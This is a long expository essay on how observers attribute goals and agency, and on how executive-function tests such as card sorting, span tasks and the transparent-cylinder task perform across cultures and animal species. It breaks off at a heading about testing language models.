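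Dennett answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He asks whether the boy believes that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand add up to 13 cents. Each answer implies other beliefs that the boy probably doesn't have. Dennett concludes that no complete set of beliefs makes sense of the mistake, and that we have to explain it from the design stance, by describing how the boy's calculation went wrong. He had earlier compared a theory of belief that permits a certain amount of irrationality to a rule of chess that permits up to *k* illegal moves.

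Dennett also doubts that we can get far by imagining ourselves in someone else's place. If we try to predict how a suspension bridge will behave by imagining that we are one, our prediction will be only as good as our knowledge of bridges. Likewise, to imagine being another person, we need some idea of what would follow from that person's beliefs, which Dennett thinks is mainly an idea of what *ought* to follow. He grants that we also learn from experience how people actually go wrong.

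Dennett is right that the boy's exact beliefs may be impossible to state, but we can say that he got the sum wrong, and expect him to do it again, without stating them. Dennett's theory also needs a standard for what a system ought to believe, and Stich doubts that there is one. Should a frog believe that an insect is flying past, that there is food, or that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? Evolution doesn't settle this, because it favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do best to treat all similar foods as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

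### Charity and humanity

Other philosophers have given observers different instructions. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), considered someone who has to work out a stranger's language and beliefs together. Under his principle of charity, she assumes that the stranger is consistent and mostly right, by her own view of what is true. Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), by which she looks for an interpretation where the stranger's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world much as ours are, even if this means attributing more mistakes.

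Suppose a man watches a roulette wheel land on red eight times in a row. He puts a week's wages on black and says, "it's due". On a fair wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green, the chance of black is still 18/37, or about 49%.

- Dennett's observer first looks for beliefs that would make the bet sensible. Perhaps someone told the man that the casino has rigged the wheel to even things out. If she finds nothing of the kind, she has to allow that he isn't fully rational.
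- Davidson's observer looks for an interpretation that makes the man right about as much as possible. By "due" he may only mean that black has come up less often than usual, which is true. She can accept that he is wrong about the odds, but only because he is right about so much else, such as that this is a wheel and that red has come up eight times.
- Grandy's observer says straight away that the man thinks black has become more likely. This is false, and it doesn't follow from what he has seen, but people commonly make this mistake and she can feel its pull herself.

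We can compare the first and last explanations by showing the man another wheel and convincing him that it is fair. If he bet because he thought the first wheel was rigged, he should no longer care about runs of red. If Grandy's observer is right, the man will wait for another run and bet on black again. The observer's prediction seems better for most gamblers.

Suppose that he bets on black whenever someone behind him coughs, and nearly always wins. People don't ordinarily infer anything about roulette from coughs, so assuming that he reasons as we do is little help. Someone who assumes that he is rational will soon suspect that an accomplice is sending him signals. An ideal of rationality is therefore often the better guide to a system that is strange but effective, while the principle of humanity is often the better guide to one that makes human mistakes. We can't use either to determine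 in advance which kind of system we are looking at.

### Animal minds

Psychologists who study animals have long disagreed about how far to rely on likeness to ourselves. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan said that their subject needs a double induction. The psychologist must first learn about minds by studying her own, then use what she has learned to interpret the behaviour she observes in an animal.

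Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, was meant to make the second step safer. Morgan had watched his terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head between the railings at various places until one day he happened to lift the latch, and he needed many more attempts before he did it smoothly. Trial and error was enough to explain the skill, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought Tony understood latches.

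Morgan knew that the simplest explanation of a dog's behaviour is often that it thinks as we do, so his canon is not a preference for simple explanations, though people often treat it as one. The canon relies on a scale of higher and lower faculties, and people usually rank their own highest.

The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks that such caution can go too far. He uses the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance humanlike traits that animals may really have. When chimpanzees and people behave alike in similar circumstances, he thinks it is simpler to suppose that the mental causes are similar than that two closely related species arrived at the same behaviour in different ways. This argument is strong for chimpanzees but weaker for wasps, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and it doesn't apply to chess programs.

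Cameron Buckner describes a different mistake in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), that of judging animals by an inflated picture of what people do. He calls it "anthropofabulation". Suppose a chimpanzee leaves a piece of food alone when a stronger rival can see it. A critic might say that she doesn't understand seeing and merely responds to where the rival's head is pointing. But people also judge what someone can see by the direction of their head and eyes. If the critic demands an understanding of sight that doesn't rely on outward signs, most people would fail too. The remedy is to find out how people really do the task before treating their supposed method as the standard. A criterion that requires deliberation before every action involves the same mistake, since people often act without it.

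### Four conditions and a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of commitments about what to count. They start from a definition with four conditions, taken largely from work by Barandiaran and others, and argue that each condition can be applied only relative to such a frame.

The first condition is individuality, which means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary might include the whole network or only its last few layers. The best policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

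The system also has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. We need a causal model to apply this distinction exactly, and Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who admit that whether such a model contains an agent can depend on which variables it includes.

Abel and colleagues' normativity condition requires the system to have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. One option is Dennett's principle that attributing the goal should be useful.

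The last condition, adaptivity, requires the system to adjust its behavior to what it encounters. A policy that assigns a move to each square of a grid adapts in the sense that it produces different moves on different squares, but the assignment itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame for later work. Some of the frame-dependence they describe is harmless. Two observers who draw different boundaries are asking about different things, so they don't have to disagree. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary condition may seem different from the others. The two senses of "adaptive" also cause no confusion once we say which we mean.

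Normativity matters more because two observers can ask about the same system and still disagree. But Abel and colleagues define a frame to include the rule for deciding which goals are meaningful, so part of their thesis is that whether something is an agent depends on what we count as an agent. Most words depend on our criteria in the same way. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't show that it is. Many frames may be possible without all being equally good. For example, we learn nothing new about what a rock will do by saying that it wants to convince us it is a rock.

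### Where the observer chooses

Across the different criteria, an observer has at least five things to choose:

| Choice | A case in which it matters |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the system | A thermostat never changes its rule, but its designers would have given it a different one if heaters cooled rooms |
| Candidate goals | A test that considers only four balloons can't discover that a triangle wants to avoid walls |
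| Timescale | An overtrained rat that presses for unwanted food in a short test would probably stop in a longer one |
| Standard of rationality | A figure that turns left probably wants A, but how probably depends on how rational we take it to be |
| Language of description | "It seeks the lamp" is a short description only in a language with a short word for lamps |

The last choice affects any test that favours short descriptions. Human languages have short names for things that matter to people, such as lamps and cheese, so goals involving those things start with an advantage. More evidence can overcome this advantage, unless the competing descriptions predict the same steps. Suppose switching to another language makes "seeks the lamp" 20 bits longer and leaves its rival "always goes east" unchanged. Under the rule that each bit halves a description's weight, this divides the odds in favour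 of the lamp by 2^20, or about a million. In the earlier example, each step towards a moved lamp multiplied those odds by 97, so four more steps would make up the difference (97^4 is about 89 million).

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from choices like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. But something can depend on a frame of reference without depending on a human mind. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are correct, and neither depends on anyone's psychology. Similarly, a computer could apply a test of agency as well as a person could, once someone had specified the boundary, the candidate goals and the other choices.

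It still matters who specifies the frame, and why. If we film a bramble over several days and play the film quickly, its shoots seem to search for something to hold. The bramble made the same movements in real time, but too slowly for us to notice. Here human perception has set the timescale. A researcher could instead base the timescale on how fast brambles grow. That would still be a choice, but an observer with very different senses would also have reason to make it.

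Our psychology may influence an attribution even if we don't look into our own minds first, a step that Morgan's double induction requires. The philosopher Radu Bogdan argues that children learn to attribute attitudes to others before they learn to attribute them to themselves, and that the two abilities develop independently. If he is right, children can't start by noticing their own desires and then project them onto other people.

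A child's own actions may still influence what she sees in others. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave 3-month-olds, who were too young to grasp things well, mittens that stuck to toys (*Action Experience Alters 3-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Others' Actions*, 2005). After using the mittens, the infants looked longer when someone reached for a new toy than when she reached for the old toy in a new place. Infants who hadn't yet used the mittens showed no difference. Those who had used them seem to have learned something about other people's goals by acting, presumably without reflecting on their own. But this can't be the only way infants learn about goals, since the older infants in Gergely's experiments expected a circle, which has no hands, to behave efficiently.

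## Executive function and the tests that measure it in people

An observer who asks whether a bramble is searching for a hold has to choose a timescale and a standard of success. Psychologists make these choices before they test executive function, the mental control that keeps behaviour on a goal. They set the goal, the time limit and the canonical response, which is the answer they count as success. This has caused little trouble in most studies because the people tested had attended much the same kind of school as the psychologists.

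### Three components and a test of each

Psychologists usually divide executive function into three components. Inhibition is holding back a response or ignoring a distraction. Working memory is keeping information in mind while using it. Switching, or cognitive flexibility, is changing rules when the situation requires it. Adele Diamond's review *Executive Functions* (2013) treats planning and reasoning as built on these three, and *Executive functions in research and practice* (2026) describes a very similar framework as widely adopted.

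John Ridley Stroop published the best-known test of inhibition in 1935. People see a list of colour words printed in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and name the ink colours as fast as they can. The words slow most people down. Stroop's students took about 63 seconds to name the colours of a hundred squares and about 110 seconds to name the ink colours of a hundred words. The 47-second difference measures how hard it was for them to hold back the words.

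Backward span is a common test of working memory. The tester reads out unrelated words, such as "river, spoon, goat, cloud", and the person repeats them in reverse order. The lists get longer until she fails, and her score is the length of the longest list she got right. In forward span she repeats the words in the order she heard them, so she has to remember them but not rearrange them.

Psychologists often test switching in children with the Dimensional Change Card Sort. One box has a picture of a blue rabbit and another has a picture of a red boat. The child gets cards showing red rabbits and blue boats. She first sorts them by colour, so a red rabbit goes in the box with the red boat. After a few cards, the tester announces a new game in which she sorts by shape, so every card now belongs in the other box. Almost all three-year-olds in schooled societies keep sorting by colour, which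 psychologists call perseverating, and almost all five-year-olds switch.

The main evidence for three components comes from *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), in which Akira Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine tests, three for each component. Three underlying abilities explained the patterns in the scores better than one did, but these abilities correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.63, so they were far from independent. Willoughby (2024) traces the component view to this kind of statistical analysis and notes growing criticism of it.

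### What else the tests measure

Much of the criticism concerns task impurity, which means that every test of executive function also measures something else. The Stroop test, for example, requires people to see colours, know their names, speak quickly and read. An adult who can't read would name the ink colours of words as fast as the colours of squares, and would seem to have perfect inhibition. The editorial *Executive Function(s)* explains that no standard test is "process pure" because control always operates through other abilities.

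Miyake's method deals with part of this problem. Suppose two tests both depend on inhibition but have nothing else in common, and scores on each correlate at 0.4 with inhibition itself. The two sets of scores will then correlate at only

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

and inhibition will account for 16% of the variation in each. With a third test, a researcher can work backwards from the correlations between tests to how strongly each one depends on inhibition. This separates inhibition from whatever is peculiar to one test, such as colour vision.

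The statistical analysis can't remove the demand that all nine tests shared, which was to follow a stranger's arbitrary instructions for no purpose of one's own. University students have practised this for years, so it produces few differences between them and has little effect on the statistics. To detect it, researchers would have to test people who haven't had the practice.

If the tests measure the control that people use in daily life, the scores should also agree with ratings by parents and teachers. In 2013, Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich reviewed studies that had collected both and found only weak correlations. They suggested that tests show how efficiently someone can process information when another person has set the goal and organised the task, while ratings show how well someone pursues goals without that help. For example, a girl might sort cards perfectly during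 a test but forget her lunch every day.

Making a test look more like ordinary life doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting everyday performance. *Executive Function(s)* describes patients with brain injuries who did badly on a simulated breakfast-making task, but their performance on it did not correlate with how well they actually cooked. When a test and a parent's rating disagree, the test isn't always at fault, because the rating also depends on how patient the parent is.

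### Control for particular goals

Sabine Doebel draws a more radical conclusion in *Rethinking Executive Function and Its Development* (2020), that control is always used for a particular goal. She thinks a child learns to use control for specific ends, such as waiting her turn, and that what the child knows, believes and values is part of the skill. For example, it helps a child wait if she understands what a queue is for and thinks pushing in is unfair. On the component view, by contrast, a child develops a general ability to inhibit and then uses it wherever she needs it.

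Her case rests partly on the weak link between test scores and everyday behaviour. She also points out that training the components has had mixed results on tasks people hadn't practised, and that nobody has shown convincingly how the ability behind a laboratory score would lead to success in later life.

An experiment with children in Japan and the United States supports her. In 2022 Kaichi Yanaoka and colleagues offered them one treat now or two if they waited. The treat was food for some children and a wrapped gift for others. Japanese children waited longer for food than for gifts, and American children did the opposite. Japanese children usually wait to eat until everyone has been served, and American children often have to wait to open their presents. General patience can't explain this result by itself, since it should have helped each group about equally with both treats.

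In *Adaptive habits*, Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues (2025) propose that people who repeatedly need control in some situations form habits of using it in similar ones, and that these habits reduce the effort control takes. They offer this as a complement to explanations based on capacity. That seems reasonable, because a general capacity could exist even if habits decide when people use it, just as a fit person may always take the lift. But a test score would then reflect both capacity and habits, and we couldn't tell from one score how much was due to each.

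### Four groups of children

Children who have never been to school are the obvious people to compare, but psychologists have rarely given them the standard tests. In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found 26 studies comparing executive function across cultures. Fifteen compared American or British people with East Asians, and only three took place where schooling was limited. Kroupin and colleagues tested 283 children in four groups:

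| Group | Children | Ages (average) | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 76 | 3–15 (7.7) | High-quality, in an industrial society |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 73 | 5–17 (10.6) | Limited, usually with no language in common with the teacher |
| Schooled Kunene | 70 | 6–18 (11.7) | High-quality, in a rural society |
| Unschooled Kunene | 64 | 5–17 (9.7) | None |

Both groups of children in Kunene, a region on the border between Namibia and Angola, came from the same closely related peoples, the Himba, Twa and Zemba. The British children were visiting a science event at the University of Nottingham, so their families may not have been typical, though psychologists often recruit children this way.

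Each child took the tests alone with an unfamiliar experimenter. Besides card sorting and the two span tests, the children took a verbal fluency test, in which they named as many animals, foods or other items of one kind as they could in two minutes. The fifth test was Luria's hand game. The experimenter makes a fist or shows an open palm, and the child copies the gesture 15 times. For the next 15 turns, the child has to do the opposite, such as making a fist when the experimenter shows a palm.

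The experimenters also checked that the children understood what to do. To pass, a child had to sort the cards correctly by the first rule, copy the gestures in the hand game, remember some words in the span tests, and name some items of the right kind in the fluency test. At least 90% of each group passed for card sorting and at least 97% for fluency. Everyone passed for forward span and the hand game. The experimenters left out of the analysis those who failed, except in backward span, where so many children had difficulty that leaving them out would have hidden the result.

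The table gives the share of children over ten who didn't switch rules in card sorting. The other columns show how far each group's average was from the British children's average, after adjusting for age and sex.

| Group | Over-tens who did not switch | Hand game (15 turns) | Fluency (items named) | Forward span (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0% | – | – | – |
| Schooled Kunene | 2% (1 of 41) | −1.6 | −13.1 | −1.2 |
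| Tsimane | 19% (6 of 31) | −1.8 | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| Unschooled Kunene | 35% (7 of 20) | −3.1 | −14.8 | −1.4 |

The 35% comes from only twenty children, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. Most of the unschooled children over ten did switch, which shows that children can learn to switch without going to school.

Kroupin and colleagues also report that schooled Kunene, Tsimane and unschooled Kunene children were 7.9, 42.9 and 61.4 times less likely to switch than British children of the same age and sex. These numbers are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. If a British child has a 98% chance of switching, the odds are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Dividing by 61.4 gives odds of about 0.8 to 1 for an unschooled Kunene child, which is a 44% chance. The same calculation gives 86% for a schooled Kunene child and 53% for a Tsimane child. The gap between the British and unschooled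 Kunene children is large, but the unschooled child is a little under half as likely to switch, not 61 times less likely.

Comparing the two Kunene groups gives a better idea of what schooling does, because the children otherwise live in similar communities. Those at school gave clearly more canonical responses in card sorting, the hand game and backward span. In fluency and forward span the differences were small and could be due to chance. (The paper's separate table of these comparisons has its row labels in the wrong order.)

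On the backward span task, all the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could reverse a list of at least two words. According to the paper's text, 50% of the Tsimane and 22% of the unschooled Kunene children could *not*, but these are probably the shares who could. The discussion refers to a large majority without good schooling who didn't reverse the words, which is consistent with the figures only if they are the shares who could. Reading them that way also reproduces the paper's statistic for the differences between the groups, 147.6, while reading them as printed gives about half that. If so, nearly four in five unschooled Kunene children did not reverse even two words, after hearing the instructions and examples up to four times.

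### What the scores can show

The results resemble some from the 1960s, when John Gay and Michael Cole asked unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia to sort cards by colour, shape or number. All of them sorted the cards once. When asked to sort them again in a different way, 35% did not, and 84% never made a third sort, although they had unlimited time. These adults managed well in their own society.

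Taken at face value, the card-sorting results would mean that a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten have less control than a British five-year-old. Kroupin and colleagues reply that ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings and collect food and firewood, which is much harder than anything most five-year-olds do. This is a strong argument against a general delay in development, but it rests on what anyone can see of the children's lives. Nobody measured how well they controlled themselves while herding.

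Hunger, stress or genes might explain some of the difference. Kroupin and colleagues answer that starvation would eventually stop a cellist from playing Bach, but that this is still a skill people learn from their culture. Twin studies in Western countries find that differences in executive function are highly heritable. But if everyone in a study has been to school, schooling can't explain the differences between them, even if all of them would have scored much lower without it.

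It is less certain that schooling caused the differences. Nobody assigned the Kunene children to go to school or stay at home, and families that send their children may differ in other ways. According to the paper, schooling's causal role remains to be confirmed. Joseph Henrich, one of its authors, went further in the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function*, saying that the comparison suggests "it's really about schooling". He added that people in these communities are extremely good at remembering cows and their owners, and bet that children in Boston would be terrible at it.

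Some of the five tests are better evidence about control than others. Schooled children may name more animals because they know more words for them, as Kroupin and colleagues acknowledge. Forward span may depend on strategies such as silently repeating the words. People can hold about four items in mind without such strategies, and only 7 of the 207 children outside the United Kingdom remembered more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 British children. This suggests that the British children had learned to rehearse the words, which is useful but isn't what most people mean by self-control.

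Card sorting and the hand game are closer to what people mean, but their check on understanding is weaker than it looks. A child who sorts by colour has shown that he can match colours and is willing to play, but not that he understood the new instruction or took it to cancel the old one. Philip Zelazo and colleagues found in 1996 that three-year-olds who go on using the old rule can often answer correctly when asked where the cards go in the new game. An older child in Kunene who answered correctly would clearly have understood the rule, but he might still be unable to stop using the old one, or he might see no reason to change.

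People who see no reason to change in one task may change readily in another. Sarah Pope and colleagues (2019) taught people a routine of several steps for reaching a target on a screen, then made a shortcut available without mentioning it. Kroupin and colleagues cite the study as a case where mostly unschooled Himba adults were more flexible than schooled Westerners, who tended to keep to the routine. The shortcut gave people a reason to change because it got them to the target sooner, whereas in card sorting the only reason to change is that the tester says so.

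A reviewer of the paper by Kroupin and colleagues suggested that the scores might reflect only familiarity with tests. Research on logic problems gives this some support. Adults without schooling often decline to reason from premises outside their experience, but do much better if the experimenter sets the problem in an imaginary world. Kroupin and colleagues reply that the children clearly understood forward span and still had very different scores, and that repeated explanations didn't help most unschooled children with backward span. They think schooling produces lasting skills and expectations, some easy to change and others not, and they don't claim that these are useful anywhere else.

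### The letters of 2026

In April 2026 the journal that had published the study printed two letters about it and a reply. In one letter, *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026), who include Doebel, argue that we should adapt the measures and keep the construct. If tests from Western countries don't validly measure executive function elsewhere, low scores in Kunene are evidence about the tests and not about executive function. On this view, Kroupin and colleagues have only added to a large body of evidence that unsuitable tests give misleading results.

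In *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalysed the data and defended the tests. The dataset included reading and mathematics scores for the children at school in Bolivia and Kunene. In both groups, children who did better on the executive function tests generally did better at reading and mathematics too. Of the 18 associations he calculated, 17 were statistically significant.

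Children who have spent longer at school should do better on all tests of this kind, so Niebaum adjusted for years of schooling. He reports that 17 of the 18 associations were still positive, but only six were statistically significant, and none of those involved card sorting. He takes the results to show that the tests measure more than exposure to school. The results support this for the span tests, but only weakly for card sorting. Years at school are also a rough measure of what a child has learned there, since one child may attend every day and another only between harvests.

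The children who had never been to school may be better evidence for Niebaum's position. Their scores rose with age on all five tests, so something that the tests measure develops without school. *Developing an Open Multi-Domain Assessment Battery Using Laboratory Tasks for Children* cites the original study for finding no universal trends in development, but scores improved with age in every group, although the rates and levels differed.

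Niebaum and Kroupin can both be right, because a test can rank people sensibly within a group even if the gap between groups has another cause. An English spelling test would probably pick out the better spellers in a French class. The class as a whole would do worse than an English one, but that wouldn't mean French children can't spell. However, Niebaum had no reading or mathematics scores for the unschooled children, and no measure of how well any of the children did outside school. His results show that the tests predict success at school for children who go to school, which is compatible with what Kroupin and colleagues argue.

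In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of fitting a test to the people who take it. One is to translate it properly and use familiar words and examples, which they say they did. The other is to test people only in circumstances that suit their existing habits, which they object to as a general requirement. A Himba girl who now spends her days herding may start school next year, and a test with school-like demands could help predict how she will manage there, even if it is unfamiliar to her.

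The disagreement is clearest over children who don't switch rules in card sorting. In a 2019 study, Jelena Obradović and colleagues took this as a sign that a child hadn't understood the task, and left those children's results out of their main analyses. Kroupin and colleagues think this discards an important finding. If people learn from their culture how readily to take up an arbitrary new rule, and this readiness helps them control themselves at school, it may be part of executive function rather than an obstacle to measuring it.

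They therefore propose "inclusive" executive functions, which are partly universal and partly specific to a culture. Previously, in 2025, they had said that the term could refer to universal capacities or to culturally specific performance, but not to both. Braem and Hommel (2019), in *Executive functions are cognitive gadgets*, had already suggested that executive functions build on ordinary associative learning and vary with culture. On the inclusive view, researchers should choose tests whose demands overlap with those that people face now or will face later. Studying what is universal would require tasks whose demands people demonstrably face everywhere.

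This is a better guide to choosing tests than whether people find them comfortable. But it makes executive function a very broad construct, and it is hard to say which useful skills it would exclude. Silently repeating a list, deferring to a teacher and knowing when a goat is about to stray could all count, because each helps someone keep to a goal.

### Asking adults about everyday behaviour

Another way to avoid arbitrary tasks is to ask adults how children behave in ordinary life. In *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)*, Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a free set of 32 questions for parents and teachers, with ten more for someone who has just given a child a series of tests. The questions cover six areas: sustained attention, holding back responses, ignoring distractions, working memory, flexibility and planning. Four of these researchers also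 signed the letter by Mazzaferro and colleagues.

Each question describes a general kind of behaviour, such as following instructions with several steps, and researchers add local examples. The English version mentioned building a fort, for instance, while the version for Bangladesh mentioned building a house with dirt or mud. The adult rates how much help the child needs, from none to a great deal. Most questionnaires instead measure how often a child has a problem, so their results depend on how often the occasion arises.

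Obradović and colleagues tried the questions on 1,738 children aged 3 to 11 in Argentina, Australia, Bangladesh, Haiti, South Africa, Sri Lanka and the United States. Older children needed less help, and the ratings agreed somewhat with one another and with the children's test scores. A six-area model fit the answers acceptably, but the areas were not statistically distinct, so the researchers also made a short, twelve-question version with a single score. This result gives little support to the idea that adults can observe separate components in daily life.

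The researchers who developed EFFORT did not test whether a given score means the same thing in different countries, because the children's ages and the adults who rated them varied too much. The results therefore can't show whether children in Haiti have more or less control than children in Australia. They designed the questions for nursery and primary school children, so EFFORT does not yet fill the gap that Kroupin and colleagues pointed out.

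In the ratings, parents and teachers also set the standard of success, instead of the psychologist. Stopping an undesirable behaviour when an adult objects counts as inhibition, but the adult decides what is undesirable. Suppose a boy keeps leaving his chores to work on a trap he is building. His mother may say that he needs constant reminders, though he has stuck to his own plan all week despite her interruptions.

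### Whose goal the score is about

Two testers with quite different habits of mind would agree on whether a child had put the red rabbit card in the box marked with a rabbit, so we can define success at a stated goal independently of the testers. Their habits matter when they infer from a failure that the child lacks control, because they are assuming that the child had adopted the goal of sorting by shape. People who have spent years at school readily take up a goal that a stranger has just invented. Testers share this habit, so they can easily overlook it.

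Everitt and colleagues had a similar difficulty with language models that built poor towers, and tried to separate a lack of skill from a lack of commitment to the goal. A tester could ask children what the new rule is, to check whether they understand it, and then make following it the only way to get something they want. If the children still put the cards in the old box, that would be much better evidence that they couldn't stop themselves. The experimenters who devalued food for rats relied on a goal the rats already had, and they too had to check that the rats wanted the food.

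Researchers who test people on goals they already have must still choose which goals to test. Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who regards herding as a basic test of attention, since a herder has to keep track of the animals, the dangers and the route all day. She finds that children in Boston do very badly at herding live goats. To make the test fairer, she creates a video game about herding, and they do much better. She has removed an unfamiliar element, but she is still measuring a kind of day-long, diffuse attention that children in Boston rarely need.

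She could look for demands that both groups of children face. Children everywhere have to remember an errand while something more interesting is going on, or stop using a familiar path when it becomes dangerous. A test based on these demands would depend less on the habits of either society, and researchers could observe how often such situations arise in each. They would still have to decide when two situations make the same demand. A blocked path in Kunene and a closed road in Boston might seem equivalent to the psychologist, but a child who knows the hills would bring very different knowledge to the problem than a child who usually travels by car.

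## Executive-function tests given to animals and AI systems

Researchers usually have to rebuild an executive-function test before using it on animals or language models, which differ from schooled people far more than children in Kunene and Boston differ from each other. For example, nobody can explain the rules of card sorting to a raven, and a text-only model can't see the coloured ink in a Stroop test.

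### The transparent cylinder

In the early 1980s, Adele Diamond studied how human infants learn to get an object out of a clear box through its open side. Biologists now test animals with a similar task:

1. The experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube while the animal watches. The tube is open at both ends, and the animal learns to reach in through one of them.
2. Once it has done this in four out of five trials in a row, a transparent tube replaces the opaque one.
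3. The animal gets ten trials. A trial counts as correct if the animal goes first to an open end, and as a failure of inhibition if it first touches the front of the tube, where it can see the food.

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) compared 567 animals of 36 species on the cylinder task and the A-not-B task, which Jean Piaget designed for infants. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move it to container B. It makes an error if it still looks under A. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' performance, and predicted it considerably better than brain size adjusted for body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but social group size made little difference.

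In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) objected that we can learn little from these results about the evolution of self-control. Psychologists usually use that term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, as with the children who could have two treats if they waited. An animal that walks round to the end of the tube gives up no reward and only has to hold back a useless movement, an ability biologists call motor self-regulation.

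### Crows, pheasants and glass

Of the 36 species, 23 were primates and only seven were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table shows their scores alongside some from 2014.

| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
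|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| **Raven** | 100% | 14.5 |
| **Jackdaw** | 97% | 5.2 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490.4 |
| **New Caledonian crow** | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | 2.9 |

Chimpanzees and ravens both completed the test without a mistake, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's. Brain size therefore doesn't reliably predict performance across distant groups of animals, though it did among the ten bird species that had taken the test by then.

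The task may still measure inhibition, since ravens may have a great deal of it despite their small brains. But the link between scores and brain size had seemed to show that the scores reflected something important about a species' mind, and the crows' results weaken that evidence. The task also can't show whether ravens or chimpanzees have more inhibition, because both got perfect scores.

Other species complicate the comparison further. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, whose brains are much smaller than a jackdaw's, averaged 80% on the cylinder task. Cats can match apes and crows, according to *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, but their performance depends on the size of the apparatus. Parrots do badly on the task, although *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* ranks them among the best animals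 at waiting for a larger reward. This is odd if waiting depends on being able to hold back a movement.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) argues that only monkeys and apes can inhibit a tempting response, because no other group did better than chance on the A-not-B task, in which animals choose among three containers. But each animal had only one test trial, and the analysis included very few bird species. Kabadayi and colleagues also point out that searching the middle container counted as a failure of inhibition, even though it had never held food and the animals had no habit of looking there. New Caledonian crows did better on this task after training to follow a person's hand movements, so an animal may fail because it didn't follow where the food went.

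The cylinder task has a similar problem, since an animal that doesn't know about transparent surfaces may reach straight for the food because it sees nothing in the way. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, tested this with 81 pheasants they had hatched in incubators so they could control what the birds had seen. Each bird did two tasks, the cylinder and a transparent barrier that it had to walk round to reach a mealworm. Some did the cylinder first and others the barrier. Birds doing either task second pecked less at the transparent surface and reached the worm sooner than birds doing that task first, although the apparatus was new to them too.

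The experienced birds were also quicker to take a free worm lying in front of the apparatus, so they may have been faster partly because they were used to the test chamber. Being used to the chamber doesn't obviously explain why they pecked less. They were also about three days older, which van Horik and colleagues think is too little to matter. Most likely, the birds had learned something about transparent obstacles in general.

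So a bird that pecks at clear plastic may lack knowledge of transparent surfaces rather than self-control. Similarly, the rats that had never eaten pellets on a full stomach kept pressing for food without knowing that it was now worth less to them. All of Kabadayi's crows had encountered transparent surfaces before. Four of the seven bird species from 2014, including zebra finches and song sparrows, improved during their ten trials, as if they were still learning what the tube was. Some of the gap between crows and other birds may therefore be due to experience. Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that researchers should establish that an animal knows about transparent surfaces before giving it the task.

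Even then, the score may reflect other things. *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, a later study of pheasants, raises the concern that a bird can improve by learning a fixed movement. In the 2018 study, pheasants that pecked more at the tube and the barrier also pecked more at unreachable mealworms under a clear lid. Their persistence counted as a failure of control, though some philosophers treat persistence as a mark of having a goal. The birds that pecked more also tended to eat more kinds of food. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) notes that this contrasts with the link between a varied diet and better inhibition across primate species. However, a pattern across species needn't hold between individuals of one species.

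van Horik and colleagues also doubt that their two tasks measure the same thing, because the number of pecks on one correlated at only 0.12 with the number on the other, which could be chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two tests of inhibition may correlate only weakly if each also measures other things, and a sample of 81 birds would usually be too small to detect a weak correlation. The result does show that a few pecks say little about how much inhibition an individual pheasant has.

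### Stroop, n-back and card sorting for language models

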